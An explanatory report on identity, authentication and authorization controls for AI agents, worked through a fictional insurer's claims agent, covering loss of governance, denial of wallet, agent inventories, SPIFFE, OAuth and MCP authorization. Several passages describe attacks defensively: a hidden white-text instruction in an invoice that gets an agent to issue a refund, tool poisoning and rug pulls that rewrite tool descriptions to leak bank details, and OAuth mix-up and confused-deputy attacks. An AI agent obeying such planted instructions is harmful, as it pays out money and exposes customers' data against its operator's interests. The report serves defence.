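# Identity and access controls against loss of governance and denial of service in AI systems

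## The two threats and what identity controls can do about them

An organisation uses identity and access controls to establish who or what is making a request of a computer system and to decide what that requester may do. Organisations first built these controls for people who log in to computers, but now also need them for agents. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as a database query or a payment, and carries them out through tools. An agent can read files, write to customers and spend money without a person approving each step.

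The operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent or model and answers for it, faces two threats. Loss of governance means the operator can no longer determine who uses the system, what it may do or when it stops. Denial of service means making a service unavailable or unusably slow for its legitimate users. Identity controls help against both because an operator can restrict, ration or cut off a user only if it can tell that user apart from the others. Even with these controls, a correctly identified agent can still act on false information or serve someone who abuses a legitimate right to use it.

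### A claims agent and the vocabulary it needs

At an imaginary insurer, claims handlers work with an agent that has four tools. They look up customer records, open documents that claimants send in, draft letters for a handler to check and post, and issue refunds. The agent relies on a model hosted by an outside provider, and each call to the model passes through a gateway, a program that the insurer runs to forward requests and return the answers. Several of the insurer's other programs use the same gateway. The provider runs a model service, a system that runs a model and answers requests over a network. It charges by the text token, the unit (a word or a piece of one) in which models read and write.

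*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent. The insurer has two of each, and its agent finds and calls all four through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Kim and colleagues also point out that programmers fix most of the workflow of ordinary software in advance, whereas an agent can decide its next step from the task and from whatever it has just read. The insurer's security staff therefore cannot work out from the code every occasion on which the agent will issue a refund, so they have to set limits at the tool.

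A principal is anyone or anything to which an organisation can grant authority and which it can hold to account for a request. Each claims handler is a principal, and so are the agent and the gateway. To prove its identity or authority, a principal presents a credential. The crudest kind in common use is the API key, a long-lived secret string that gives whoever holds it access to a service. An access token is a credential too, but usually a short-lived one, and it states what its holder may do. (Access tokens and text tokens have nothing in common except the word.)

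Suppose the claims agent asks the refund tool to pay £400 on a claim. Authentication checks that the request really comes from the claims agent. Authorization determines whether that agent may make this payment on this claim. Systems often authenticate the agent well but authorize it too broadly, letting it pay anyone any amount.

### Loss of governance

The phrase "loss of governance" comes from cloud computing. *Cloud Computing* (Catteddu and Hogben, 2009), a risk assessment for the European Union's network security agency, ENISA, used it for what happens when a company moves its computing to an outside provider. The customer "necessarily cedes control" to the provider "on a number of issues which may affect security". This becomes a problem when the contract doesn't commit the provider to take over the security work, because then neither party does it. For instance, a provider may forbid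 its customers to scan its systems for weaknesses or test them by simulated attack, without promising to run such tests itself. ENISA's slides on the same risk add that customers get very limited logs. The provider may also hand work to subcontractors the customer has never heard of, or come under a new owner who changes the terms.

Catteddu and Hogben rated both the probability and the impact of this risk as very high. These ratings are estimates, not counts of incidents. They rated the impact as very high for customers who rent bare computing capacity, but low for those who use finished software over the internet. The low rating may suit a hosted model that only answers questions, since it resembles finished software, but it fits agents poorly. The model behind the claims agent helps decide who gets a refund, and it does so inside the insurer's own systems.

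Applying the phrase "loss of governance" to AI is an interpretation. The cloud customer in the 2009 assessment gave up control to one known provider under a contract. An operator of AI agents can lose control that way, but can also lose it to its own staff and programs with no provider involved. The 2009 assessment gives this wider reading some support, because the first two weaknesses Catteddu and Hogben list under loss of governance are unclear roles and poor enforcement of role definitions, and both can occur within a single organisation. *Cloud Security Guide for SMEs* (Dekker and Liveri, 2015), ENISA's later version for small firms, also supports it. It assigns buildings and hardware to the provider in every type of cloud service, but leaves the customer to manage user accounts and permissions, which the customer can therefore neglect.

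Loss of governance takes four forms in an AI system, the most basic of which is the unknown principal. If someone in the insurer's marketing department copies the claims agent's API key into her own program, the gateway receives valid requests from a program that nobody in claims knows exists.

Even with no outsider involved, the claims agent has excess authority if its records tool can open any customer's file when the task concerns only one, or if its refund tool accepts any amount. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of security risks, calls a closely related problem excessive agency and traces it to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of risks to applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt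 Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

Authority can also last longer than it should. For example, a handler leaves but her access stays open. Or the insurer discovers that the agent is misbehaving, but six other programs depend on the same API key. The insurer can revoke the key (revoking means ending a credential or a grant before it would expire), but doing so would also stop the other six programs, so it will hesitate while the agent keeps running.

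The remaining form, dependence on a provider, is the original one. The provider can change the model or the terms, suffer an outage, or end the insurer's access. Catteddu and Hogben treated service termination as a separate risk with very high impact, and noted that customers found it hard to move to a competitor. They also described a dependence that is easier to overlook, on a third party's sign-in service, where an interruption can make everything behind it unavailable.

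### Denial of service and denial of wallet

In a typical denial-of-service attack, an attacker floods a website with requests. Limiting the number of requests is a reasonable defence because most take about the same amount of work to serve. It works poorly for a model service, where the work depends on how many text tokens the model reads and writes. For example, a hypothetical request for a two-line summary of a short letter might use 600 input tokens and 100 output tokens, while a request to rewrite a set of claim documents might use 150,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. The second request is about 243 times the size of the first. A limit of 60 requests a minute would allow 42,000 tokens a minute from someone sending short letters and 10.2 million from someone sending long files.

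An attacker can inflate a model's input or its output. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that make a model generate far more than it should. OWASP's *LLM04*, an entry in the organisation's first list for language models, describes floods of input that just fit the context window, the maximum length of text a model can handle at once. The entry also includes a scenario that is more difficult for access control because the attacker sends no request. A tool is collecting web pages to answer a harmless question, and text on one page causes it to request many more. If that text were in a claimant's document, the resulting traffic would reach the insurer's gateway with the claims agent's valid credential and would be traced to a handler who had done nothing wrong.

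Heavy load can also exhaust the budget behind a metered service, even if the service stays up. This is called denial of wallet. Cloud systems make it possible because they add capacity as demand grows, so the bill rises while users notice nothing. A hard spending cap limits the bill, but the service stops for everyone once the cap is reached.

Catteddu and Hogben had described the same thing in 2009 as economic denial of service. In one of their cases, an attacker takes over a customer's account and spends at the customer's expense. In another, there is no attacker, but a customer who set no effective limits meets an unexpected load. They list five weaknesses under this risk. Four concern access, including failures to remove users who should no longer have it, and the fifth is the absence of caps. They thought the probability low, but they wrote before anyone sold the use of language models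 by the text token.

OWASP later gave more weight to cost. Its first list, in 2023, had a category called Model Denial of Service, which mentioned high bills as a possible side effect of an attack on availability. The 2025 list replaced it with Unbounded Consumption because, according to OWASP (2024), the old category left out resource management and unexpected costs, which had become pressing in large deployments. The new definition describes the flaw rather than the symptom. According to OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an application has this flaw when it lets users conduct "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (runs of the model on some input). The flaw can lead to outages, ruinous bills, and the theft of a model by someone who collects enough of its answers to train a copy.

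The change makes sense for outages and bills, because the same missing limit permits both. It fits model copying less well, because someone could copy a model by spreading the queries over months, paying for all of them and never slowing the service for other users.

Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in the list OWASP (2026) published in August. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs needed to tackle the problem. The ranking combines practitioners' judgement with incident records, so a higher place is evidence of concern but only weak evidence of more attacks.

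Each threat can lead to the other. OWASP cites an incident at Sourcegraph, which makes code-search software, in which an intruder used an administrator's leaked access token to change the rate limits, the caps on how much one principal may consume in a period. This allowed abnormal volumes of requests. Conversely, Catteddu and Hogben warn that an attacker can sometimes force an overloaded system to "fail open", or let requests through without checking them.

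### What an identity makes possible

Once each principal has an identity of its own, an operator can attribute requests, limit them and revoke the right to make them.

Attribution addresses the problem of the unknown principal. The OWASP AI Exchange's *2. Input threats* advises operators to log the date, time and user of each use of a model, together with the inputs and outputs, so that they can reconstruct an incident. Such a log is of little use if seven programs share one API key, because all the entries show the same user. To counter denial of service, the insurer needs attribution to identify the caller whose consumption is climbing, and a separate control to stop that caller.

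An authority limit sets which tools the claims agent may call, for which customers and up to what sum, and so addresses excess authority. A rate limit sets how much a principal may consume, and so addresses exhausted capacity and budgets. Both limits must be tied to an identity. If all callers share one identity, they also share one rate limit, and an attacker who uses it up locks out the claims handlers.

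Revocation removes authority that is no longer needed, and it lets the insurer cut off one runaway agent while its other programs keep working. This requires the agent to have its own identity, so the shared API key is also a problem here, because revoking it cuts off every program that uses it. None of these controls does much about dependence on a provider. The insurer can decide which of its agents may call the hosted model, but its access controls cannot make the provider keep serving the model.

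Identity controls also cannot tell whether a properly authorised request is a good idea. Kim and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will later read. For example, a claimant might upload a repair invoice with a line in white type that tells the reader to refund £450 to a certain bank account. If the insurer allows the agent to refund up to £500 per claim and the agent complies, every check passes, because the request carries a genuine access token, the agent has the right to issue refunds, and the sum is within the limit. Kim and colleagues list false data as a separate route, and a wrong account number on an otherwise honest-looking invoice may be enough without any instruction. A dishonest claims handler could get an improper refund approved without using either method.

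Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list for the third edition in a row, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, Infosecurity Magazine reports. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight it hard, so fewer clean cases reach the public record. That is plausible, but the public record can't be used to test it. OWASP therefore advises assuming that someone will get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model may do and what its outputs may reach. This advice is sound even if the explanation is wrong. In the insurer's case, the restriction was the £500 limit on refunds. It did not prevent the fraud, but without it an attacker could have used the line in white type to request £50,000.

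## Listing and identifying every person, agent and tool

The insurer can apply its £500 refund limit only to agents it knows about. Before setting limits, a firm has to list the people, agents and tools that can make requests, and give each an identity that other systems can check. People are the easiest to list, because most firms already have staff records and an identity provider, a service that holds accounts and signs users in.

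Programs are harder to list than people, and there are far more of them. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites a ratio of over 80 machine identities to each human one in companies, while *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites 144 to one. Both figures include API keys and ordinary automated accounts as well as agents, so they show roughly how many identities have to be searched, but not how many agents there are. *AI Identity* also cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, 45.6% run them on shared API keys, and the rest use credentials that belong to people.

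### Where to look for agents

No single record covers every agent, so the insurer's security staff need to compare several.

| Where to look | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Registered programs, and outside applications to which staff have granted access | Agents that use a person's own login or an API key |
| Cloud accounts | Running programs, scheduled jobs and hosted models | Agents on laptops or inside a supplier's product |
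| Gateway logs | Callers that reach a model through the gateway | Callers that go straight to the provider |
| Tool connections | Programs that have connected to each MCP server | Agents that work through a web browser |
| Billing | Model accounts and subscriptions, including those that staff claim as expenses | Free accounts |

Billing is a useful check on the gateway logs. Suppose the model provider's invoice covers 900 million text tokens for a month in which the gateway logged 780 million. The other 120 million probably came from callers that bypassed the gateway, and the provider's breakdown by API key may show which ones.

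Agents on staff laptops are the hardest to find. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how people run agents on their own machines under their own accounts. Such an agent can impersonate its user and is hard to include in a central register. The insurer can search its laptops for known agent programs and for files that configure MCP connections. It should also ask its staff what agents they use, and they will answer more honestly if they know they won't get into trouble.

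### What to record, and how an entry changes

Each entry needs a named owner, a purpose, the model and its version, the tools, the credentials, the place where the agent runs, and an expiry date. For the claims agent, the owner might be the head of motor claims, with a deputy, and the purpose might be to help handlers answer claimants and issue refunds. A reviewer needs to know the purpose to tell whether a permission is excessive. The entry should name each credential without containing it, or anyone who steals the inventory gets all the credentials too.

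*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. It argues for attaching an agent's model, version and capabilities to its identity, so that other systems can base access on the risk the agent poses. An expiry date forces someone to decide whether to keep the agent.

Before the identity system issues a credential for a new agent, the insurer should have one person accept responsibility for the agent as its owner and a second person approve its tools. Developers who can get the credential first have little reason to complete these steps later. A new tool, model or owner should require fresh approval. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over within, say, two weeks, the insurer should suspend the agent.

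A firm with dozens of applications can't do all this reliably by hand. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), the standard for automating it, defines a common format for identity records and a set of web requests that create, change and delete them. When a claims handler leaves, the personnel system notifies the identity provider, which sends a SCIM request to each connected application, and each application closes her account.

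South describes an experimental draft that would add a record type for agents, AgenticIdentity, with its own attributes, owners and group memberships. The identity provider could then open accounts for the claims agent in the records and refund systems, update both when the owner changes, and delete both when the insurer retires the agent. South recommends deleting the identity as well as revoking its current credentials. The inventory should keep the retired agent's entry, marked as closed, so that the insurer can still tell which agent made a payment in an old log.

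SCIM doesn't handle authentication or authorisation, and it covers only registered agents and the applications that support it. An application may fail to carry out a delete request, so the insurer should regularly compare each application's accounts with the inventory.

### How a program proves its identity

Listing the claims agent doesn't stop another program from posing as it. A program that starts unattended has nobody to type a password, so developers often store a secret alongside it. Anyone who copies that secret can impersonate the program.

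The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) removes the need for this stored secret. It is a standard for naming running programs, which it calls workloads, and for the documents that prove those names. SPIRE is software that checks the workloads and issues the documents. For the claims agent, the process works as follows:

1. An administrator registers a name for the agent and the properties that a program must have to receive it. For example, it must run from a particular program image (a packaged copy of the code) and under a particular system account.
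2. Every machine runs a small SPIRE helper program. The helper proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is on, for instance with a statement that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The claims agent starts and asks the helper for an identity, without presenting any secret. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking and checks its properties. This check is called attestation.
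4. If the properties match, SPIRE issues an identity document, usually a certificate that contains the agent's name and a public key. The certificate might last an hour, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires.
5. The agent calls the gateway over mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, each side presents a certificate, proves that it holds the matching private key, and checks that an authority it trusts signed the other side's certificate. The gateway can then apply the limits set for the claims agent.

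Someone who copies the certificate can't use it without the private key, and a thief who has both can use them only until the certificate expires. SPIFFE also allows a signed text document in place of a certificate. The document is easier to pass through some systems, but a thief may be able to reuse a copy until it expires.

A shared service account, which an organisation creates for programs instead of a person, provides much weaker evidence because the logs don't show which program used it, as with the insurer's shared API key. NIST points out that even an API key used by only one program doesn't prove identity, since a copy of the key works just as well.

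But both are quick to set up, and many services accept them. SPIRE requires a server, a helper on every machine and someone to maintain the registrations. A firm with one agent and two tools could reasonably start with API keys, as long as each program has its own key and someone sets a date for replacing them.

SPIRE also depends on control of the platform. An outside company can't inspect the insurer's machines, so South considers this kind of identity hard to extend across organisations. The model provider may still require an API key. South suggests a gateway can accept an agent's own identity and exchange it for the credential an older service expects. The insurer's seven programs could then each have an identity at the gateway, and only the gateway would hold the provider's key.

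If the administrator registers the claims agent with only the requirement that it run on a certain machine, every program on that machine can obtain the agent's identity. The administrator can test for this by starting an altered copy of the agent and an unrelated program on the same machine, then confirming that SPIRE issues that identity to neither.

Even with careful registration, attestation proves only which program is calling. Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". The claims agent would still have a valid certificate while it followed an instruction hidden in a repair invoice.

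### Tools as principals

The refund tool can move money, so the insurer should treat it as a principal, with its own entry and owner. The tool should also prove its identity to the agent. Mutual TLS does this if the insurer runs both. The tool's entry should include the credential it uses to reach the payment system. South notes that MCP has not fully standardised how a tool's server authenticates to the systems behind it, so developers often build their own methods.

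The insurer also needs to know that an outside tool is still the one it approved. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it expects. The model uses the description to decide when and how to call the tool. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this, called tool poisoning, in which an attacker offers a tool that copies the name and description of a trusted one. As of mid-2025, MCP had no built-in way for the agent's software to verify which tool was genuine.

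In a rug pull, the supplier changes a tool after someone has approved it. For example, the supplier of the insurer's document tool could edit the tool's description to instruct the model to include the claimant's bank details in every request. If the agent's software recorded the approval only under the tool's name, it would not ask for approval again.

Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension to MCP, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), in which the provider signs each tool's definition with a private key. The definition contains the tool's description, inputs and outputs, permissions and version number. The agent's software checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails. It then compares the version number and a hash (a short fingerprint of the text that changes when the text does) with those it stored when the tool was approved. A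 new version requires new approval, as does a definition whose content has changed but whose version number has not, which the software logs as tampering. The operator's policy determines whether to allow an older version if the server offers one.

A valid signature confirms who issued the definition but not that the tool behaves as described. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts searching the user's documents for financial terms and uploading what it finds, while still labelled version 1.0. If only the code on the server has changed, the definition and its hash stay the same. They suggest adding a hash of the specification for the tool's underlying interface. This would reveal a change to the interface, but a tool can start copying documents to a new place without changing its interface. They also acknowledge that an attacker who obtains the provider's private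 key can forge signatures.

The insurer can narrow this gap for tools it runs itself by having SPIRE attest the exact program image. It can't check an outside tool's code this way, so it has to limit what the agent may send to that tool.

The insurer can get part of ETDI's benefit without waiting for suppliers to adopt it. If its MCP traffic also passes through a gateway, that gateway can store a hash of each approved definition and block the tool when the hash changes. This alerts the security staff, though it doesn't prove who wrote the definition. ETDI instead prompts the user to approve changes, and NIST warns that people who see too many such prompts learn to click "allow" without thinking. The insurer can test the block by changing one word in the description of a test tool.

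### Program, instance or task

The insurer might run one copy of the claims agent at night and forty on a Monday morning. If the identity belongs to the program, all forty share one entry, one owner and one rate limit, which makes them easy to review. But the logs don't show which copy misbehaved, and revoking the identity stops all of them.

Giving each running instance its own identity solves both problems, but it creates too many short-lived identities for a person to review one by one. Otsuka and colleagues say workload identity can tell thousands of simultaneous copies apart. In SPIRE this depends on the configuration, because copies that match the same registration receive the same name. Otsuka and colleagues also note that anyone with a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) can run many copies, so an operator can't guarantee that an instance is unique without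 tying its identity to hardware.

Giving an agent a separate identity for each task limits the damage most. If an attacker uses a hidden instruction to take over the agent while it works on one claim, an identity restricted to that claim exposes only one customer's file. But some other system has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, which is hard when the agent plans its own work. Task identities also make an agent's record harder to follow over time, unless each one refers back to something more permanent.

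For most operators, the best arrangement is probably to give the program a lasting identity and an inventory entry, record an instance number in the logs, and issue a short-lived access token for each task. South expects companies in the near term to use something like this program identity, a workload identity with added labels for the agent's model, provider and version.

The operator still has to decide when a changed agent counts as a new one. A reasonable rule is to keep the agent's entry but require new approval when its model or tools change, and to open a new entry when its purpose changes, because the owner accepted responsibility for the old purpose.

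### NIST's concept paper and what followed

In February 2026, NIST asked for public comment on ideas for a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask which metadata is essential to an agent's identity, and whether it should be fixed or depend on the task. They also ask whether to tie identities to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce this. The standards under consideration include SPIFFE/SPIRE and SCIM. The first phase would cover agents inside companies but not external agents from untrusted sources, which are harder to identify because the company doesn't control them.

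Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's authors, reports in a conference programme entry, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the paper received over 600 formal responses. NIST drew on these for *Back to the Future* in August and for ten design tenets published on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets. Under these, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it, and the insurer's shared API key meets neither requirement.

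NIST's public pages give no sign that the demonstration work has started, so operators have principles from NIST but no tested design to copy. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes a "potential" project and lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.) Galluzzo's entry for a talk on 10 November calls the project "planned". Biometric Update reports that NIST intends to run demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with example builds. It also reports that NIST accepts that current standards don't fully meet every tenet.

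### Dormant agents and a test of the inventory

An inventory goes out of date quickly if nobody removes old agents. The vendor Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks for a 2026 report. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. Someone outside the company could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned web request. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them.

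Arrakis has a commercial interest in making forgotten agents look like a serious problem, and its customers may not be typical companies. The 60-day figure also includes agents that run only once a quarter. The 180-day figure should exclude most of these, so 44% is the better estimate of the share of agents that Arrakis's customers had abandoned. An operator can distinguish abandoned agents from infrequently run ones more precisely by recording how often each agent should run. A quarterly agent that has missed two runs is probably no longer needed.

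A firm can test its inventory by calculating the share of observed agent calls that trace to a listed agent whose owner still works at the firm and has recently confirmed the role. It takes a week of calls from the gateway and tool logs, matches each call's identity to a single current entry, and looks up the owner in the personnel system. For example, if 16,000 of 200,000 calls match no entry, 9,000 match an agent whose owner has left, and the remaining 175,000 pass, the share is 87.5%. Calls made with a shared API key fail the test even if the key is in the inventory.

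The share can be high even when a dangerous caller is unlisted. An unlisted program that issues three refunds a week has almost no effect on a figure based on 200,000 calls, so the insurer should calculate the share for refunds separately and also count the unlisted credentials. The figure also leaves out calls that bypass the logs, and the insurer needs the provider's invoice to detect them. Dormant agents make no calls, so they can't lower the share. To find them, the insurer has to check the list of enabled agents for any that have missed their expected runs, then ask each owner whether to keep the agent.

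## Passing a person's authority to an agent

The inventory test traces each call back to an agent and its owner. The head of motor claims owns the claims agent, but dozens of handlers use it, so the insurer also needs to know which handler asked for a refund. Each handler therefore needs a way to delegate some of her authority to the agent without letting it impersonate her.

### Impersonation and delegation

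The quickest way to let an agent act for a handler is to give it her password, or to run it in a browser where she is already signed in. The agent can then do everything she can, including things unrelated to claims, such as opening her payslips. The refund system's log shows only her name, so if £450 goes to the wrong account, the insurer can't tell whether she or the agent sent it, and she can't prove that she didn't. To stop the agent, the insurer has to lock her account, which stops her work too.

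This is impersonation, in which a service cannot distinguish the agent from the person it acts for. In delegation, the handler passes part of her authority to the agent, and the record names both of them. The insurer can then let her refund up to £5,000 herself but only up to £500 through the agent, and it can cut off the agent without interrupting her work.

Impersonation remains common because it works with any website, whereas delegation works only if the service accepts a credential made for delegation.

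### How an agent gets an access token

OAuth, the standard behind most "connect this app to your account" buttons, lets a person authorise a program without giving it her password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses a draft version, OAuth 2.1. Its official specification, *Authorization* (2026), makes OAuth optional and applies it only to tools that an agent reaches over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A tool that runs on the agent's machine and exchanges text directly with the agent should take its credentials from its environment instead, so it gets none of the protections below.

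The flow involves the handler, the tool, a client (the program that connects to tools for the agent) and an authorization server, which signs people in and issues access tokens. When the claims agent first needs the refund tool, the flow runs like this:

1. The client calls the tool without an access token. The tool refuses, and its reply gives the scopes that the request needs and the address of a document naming the tool's authorization server. Because the client learns exactly which scopes it needs, it has no reason to ask for more, and an attacker who later hijacks the agent gets less. The authorization server has to use encrypted connections, so nobody on the network can alter its replies.
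2. The client identifies itself with a client ID. The authorization server knows which return addresses belong to that ID. An attacker might send the handler a link that contains the claims agent's ID and his own return address, but the authorization server requires an exact match and refuses.
3. The client opens the handler's browser at the authorization server. She signs in there, so the agent never sees her password. A consent page then shows her which program wants access and to what, which stops a program from getting access without her knowledge.
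4. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. Another program might intercept the code on the way. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes a stolen code useless. Before opening the browser, the client invents a random secret and sends the authorization server only a hash of it. To redeem the code, the client must send the secret itself, and the authorization server checks that it produces the same hash. A thief can't work back from the hash to the secret.
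5. In both of its requests to the authorization server, the client gives the address of the tool it wants to use. The authorization server writes that address into the access token as its audience, and the tool must refuse an access token with any other audience. Without this rule, a malicious document tool could take the access token that the claims agent sent it and use it to issue refunds.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires PKCE, and a client must stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it. Clients must also always name the tool they want a token for, but some authorization servers ignore the name, so the operator has to inspect a real access token to see whether its audience is that tool.

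The specification also forbids a tool from forwarding the access token it received, so the refund tool needs a separate token for the payment system behind it. This limits the damage if the payment system leaks its credentials, but the payment system's log may not include the handler's name unless the new token does.

Consent can fail even when every step works as designed. Suppose an outside supplier's tool connects many client programs to a document store, using a single client ID at the store. The handler approves the tool once, and the store leaves a cookie in her browser to avoid asking again. An attacker then registers his own program with the tool and sends her a link. When she opens it, the store finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the attacker receives an authorization code. Security engineers call such a tool a confused deputy because it uses its authority for the wrong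 party. Model Context Protocol guidance describes this attack, and the specification requires such a tool to ask the user about each newly registered program before sending her on to the store.

### What changed in July 2026

The latest revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) appeared on 28 July 2026, as Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) confirms. It retired an older way of identifying clients and closed some gaps. The November 2025 revision already had PKCE, the audience check, a new way to identify clients and a procedure for requesting further scopes, so the July revision changed the authorization flow less than some descriptions suggest.

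The retired method, dynamic client registration, lets any program get a client ID from an authorization server immediately on request. Parecki (2025) calls it a massive barrier to companies adopting MCP. He also says that poorly written clients register again every time a user logs in, so the server accumulates unused entries. He co-wrote the draft standard for the replacement and so isn't neutral, but his complaint about unused entries is easy to check on any server that offers dynamic registration.

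Under the replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents, the client's ID is a web address. The document at that address gives the client's name and return addresses. The authorization server fetches the document and checks that the document's ID matches the address exactly. An attacker can copy the ID but can't add a return address without taking over the website. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), dynamic registration remains available for authorization servers that don't support the new documents, and the project's policy gives users at least twelve months before it removes a deprecated feature.

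The documents don't help much when the client runs on someone's laptop, because its return address is a port on that laptop and another program there can listen on the same port. If one does, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal for the documents, the authorization server would still see the right document and the user would still see the right name. Fetching the documents also puts the authorization server at risk, because a stranger can give it an address on the company's internal network to fetch. The insurer runs both the claims agent and the refund tool, so it can avoid both the lookup and open registration by entering the client by hand in advance. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) puts such pre-registration first in its order of preference.

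The issuer check is new, and it stops mix-up attacks, which PKCE does not. Suppose an attacker controls the authorization server of an outside document tool. When the handler connects that tool, the attacker's server redirects her browser to the insurer's own authorization server, where she signs in as usual. The insurer's server returns a code to the client. Because the client started the login with the attacker's server, it sends the code and the PKCE secret there. The attacker can then redeem the code at the insurer's server. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, an analysis by the security vendor Tigera, quotes the check's designers as saying the attack is more prevalent in MCP, where one client deals with many servers.

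Since July, the client has had to record which authorization server it intends to use and compare this with the issuer named in the reply. If the two differ, even by a trailing slash, it must discard the reply. But the Model Context Protocol specification only recommends that authorization servers include the issuer name. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check, and the attack still works. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to make the name compulsory. Until then, the insurer should confirm that its own authorization server sends it.

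A related rule requires a client to record which authorization server issued each credential it stores, and never to send that credential to any other server. This prevents a tool from collecting stored credentials by directing the client to a new authorization server.

The July revision also changed step-up authorization, the procedure for requesting further scopes. The claims agent can start with permission only to read claims. When it first tries to issue a refund, the tool rejects the request and names the missing scope, and the client requests a new access token from the authorization server. Clients that asked only for the missing scope could lose the ones they already had, so the specification now has them request the old and new scopes together.

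This saves the handler from repeated consent pages, but the agent's authority only grows. An agent that issued one refund at 9 a.m. may still be able to issue refunds at 5 p.m. The insurer can prevent this by starting each claim with a new, narrow access token. No handler is available at night. Under the specification, a client acting on its own behalf may then abandon the request, which is the safer choice for refunds.

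### Consent by the organisation

Ordinarily, every handler has to approve every tool. Security staff have no central record of these approvals, and a handler can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced in June that an MCP extension meant to solve these problems was stable.

The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension gives the decision to the organisation's identity provider. The handler signs in to the client through the identity provider, as she does for email, and the client keeps a signed statement of who she is. When the client needs the refund tool, it sends this statement to the identity provider, which checks whether the insurer's access policy allows the request. The policy might, for instance, require her to belong to the motor claims group. If she meets the policy's requirements,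 the identity provider issues a short-lived signed document addressed to the tool's authorization server. The client exchanges that document for an access token, and the handler never sees a consent page.

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), the standard for the signed document, is still a draft. It gives the final decision to the tool's authorization server, which can reject the document or grant fewer scopes. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, says it still issues its own access tokens under this arrangement.

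Consent by the organisation suits the insurer better than consent by the handler, because the customer records aren't hers and she shouldn't decide which programs may read them. The drawback is that one mistake in a group's settings gives a tool to everyone in the group, and nobody sees a consent page that might have prompted them to question it.

The extension's guide also claims that revoking access at the identity provider takes effect immediately for every client. Revocation does immediately stop clients from getting new access tokens, but a tool may keep accepting existing ones until they expire, because its own authorization server issued them. In a sample reply in the draft by Parecki and colleagues, an access token lasts 24 hours. The insurer should ask each supplier how long its access tokens last before relying on the guide's claim.

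Support is still patchy. The Model Context Protocol announcement names Okta as the first identity provider and lists seven tool suppliers. One of them, Atlassian, describes the feature as a private beta in its own post.

### When one agent calls another

Everything so far involves one person and one agent. Suppose the insurer adds a reviewing agent that checks each letter for wrong sums before a handler posts it. The claims agent could give the reviewing agent its own access token. The letters tool would then log the reviewing agent's requests under the claims agent's name, which is impersonation again, this time between two programs.

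Token exchange, an OAuth standard from 2020, avoids this. The claims agent sends the reviewing agent the letter's number and an access token whose audience is the reviewing agent. The letters tool would reject that token, so the reviewing agent sends it to the authorization server and asks for one that the letters tool will accept. The reviewing agent also proves its own identity, for example with its SPIFFE certificate. The authorization server checks that the insurer allows this handover and issues the new access token.

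An access token of this kind consists of named fields. The standards call them claims, which is awkward at an insurer. With short names in place of web addresses, the reviewing agent's access token would contain:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | insurer-login | The authorization server that issued it |
| `sub` | handler-217 | The person whose authority it carries |
| `act` | reviewing-agent, with claims-agent nested inside | The agent acting now, and the one that called it |
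| `aud` | letters-tool | The only service that may accept it |
| `scope` | letters:read | What the agent may do there |
| `letter` | L-8841 | The one letter it covers (a field the insurer defines itself) |
| `exp` | 10:05 | When it expires, five minutes after issue |

The reviewing agent can do very little with it:

| Service | Request | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Letters tool | Read letter L-8841 | Accept |
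| Letters tool | Change letter L-8841 | Refuse, because the scope covers only reading |
| Letters tool | Read letter L-8842 | Refuse, because it covers a different letter |
| Letters tool | Read letter L-8841 at 10:06 | Refuse, because it has expired |
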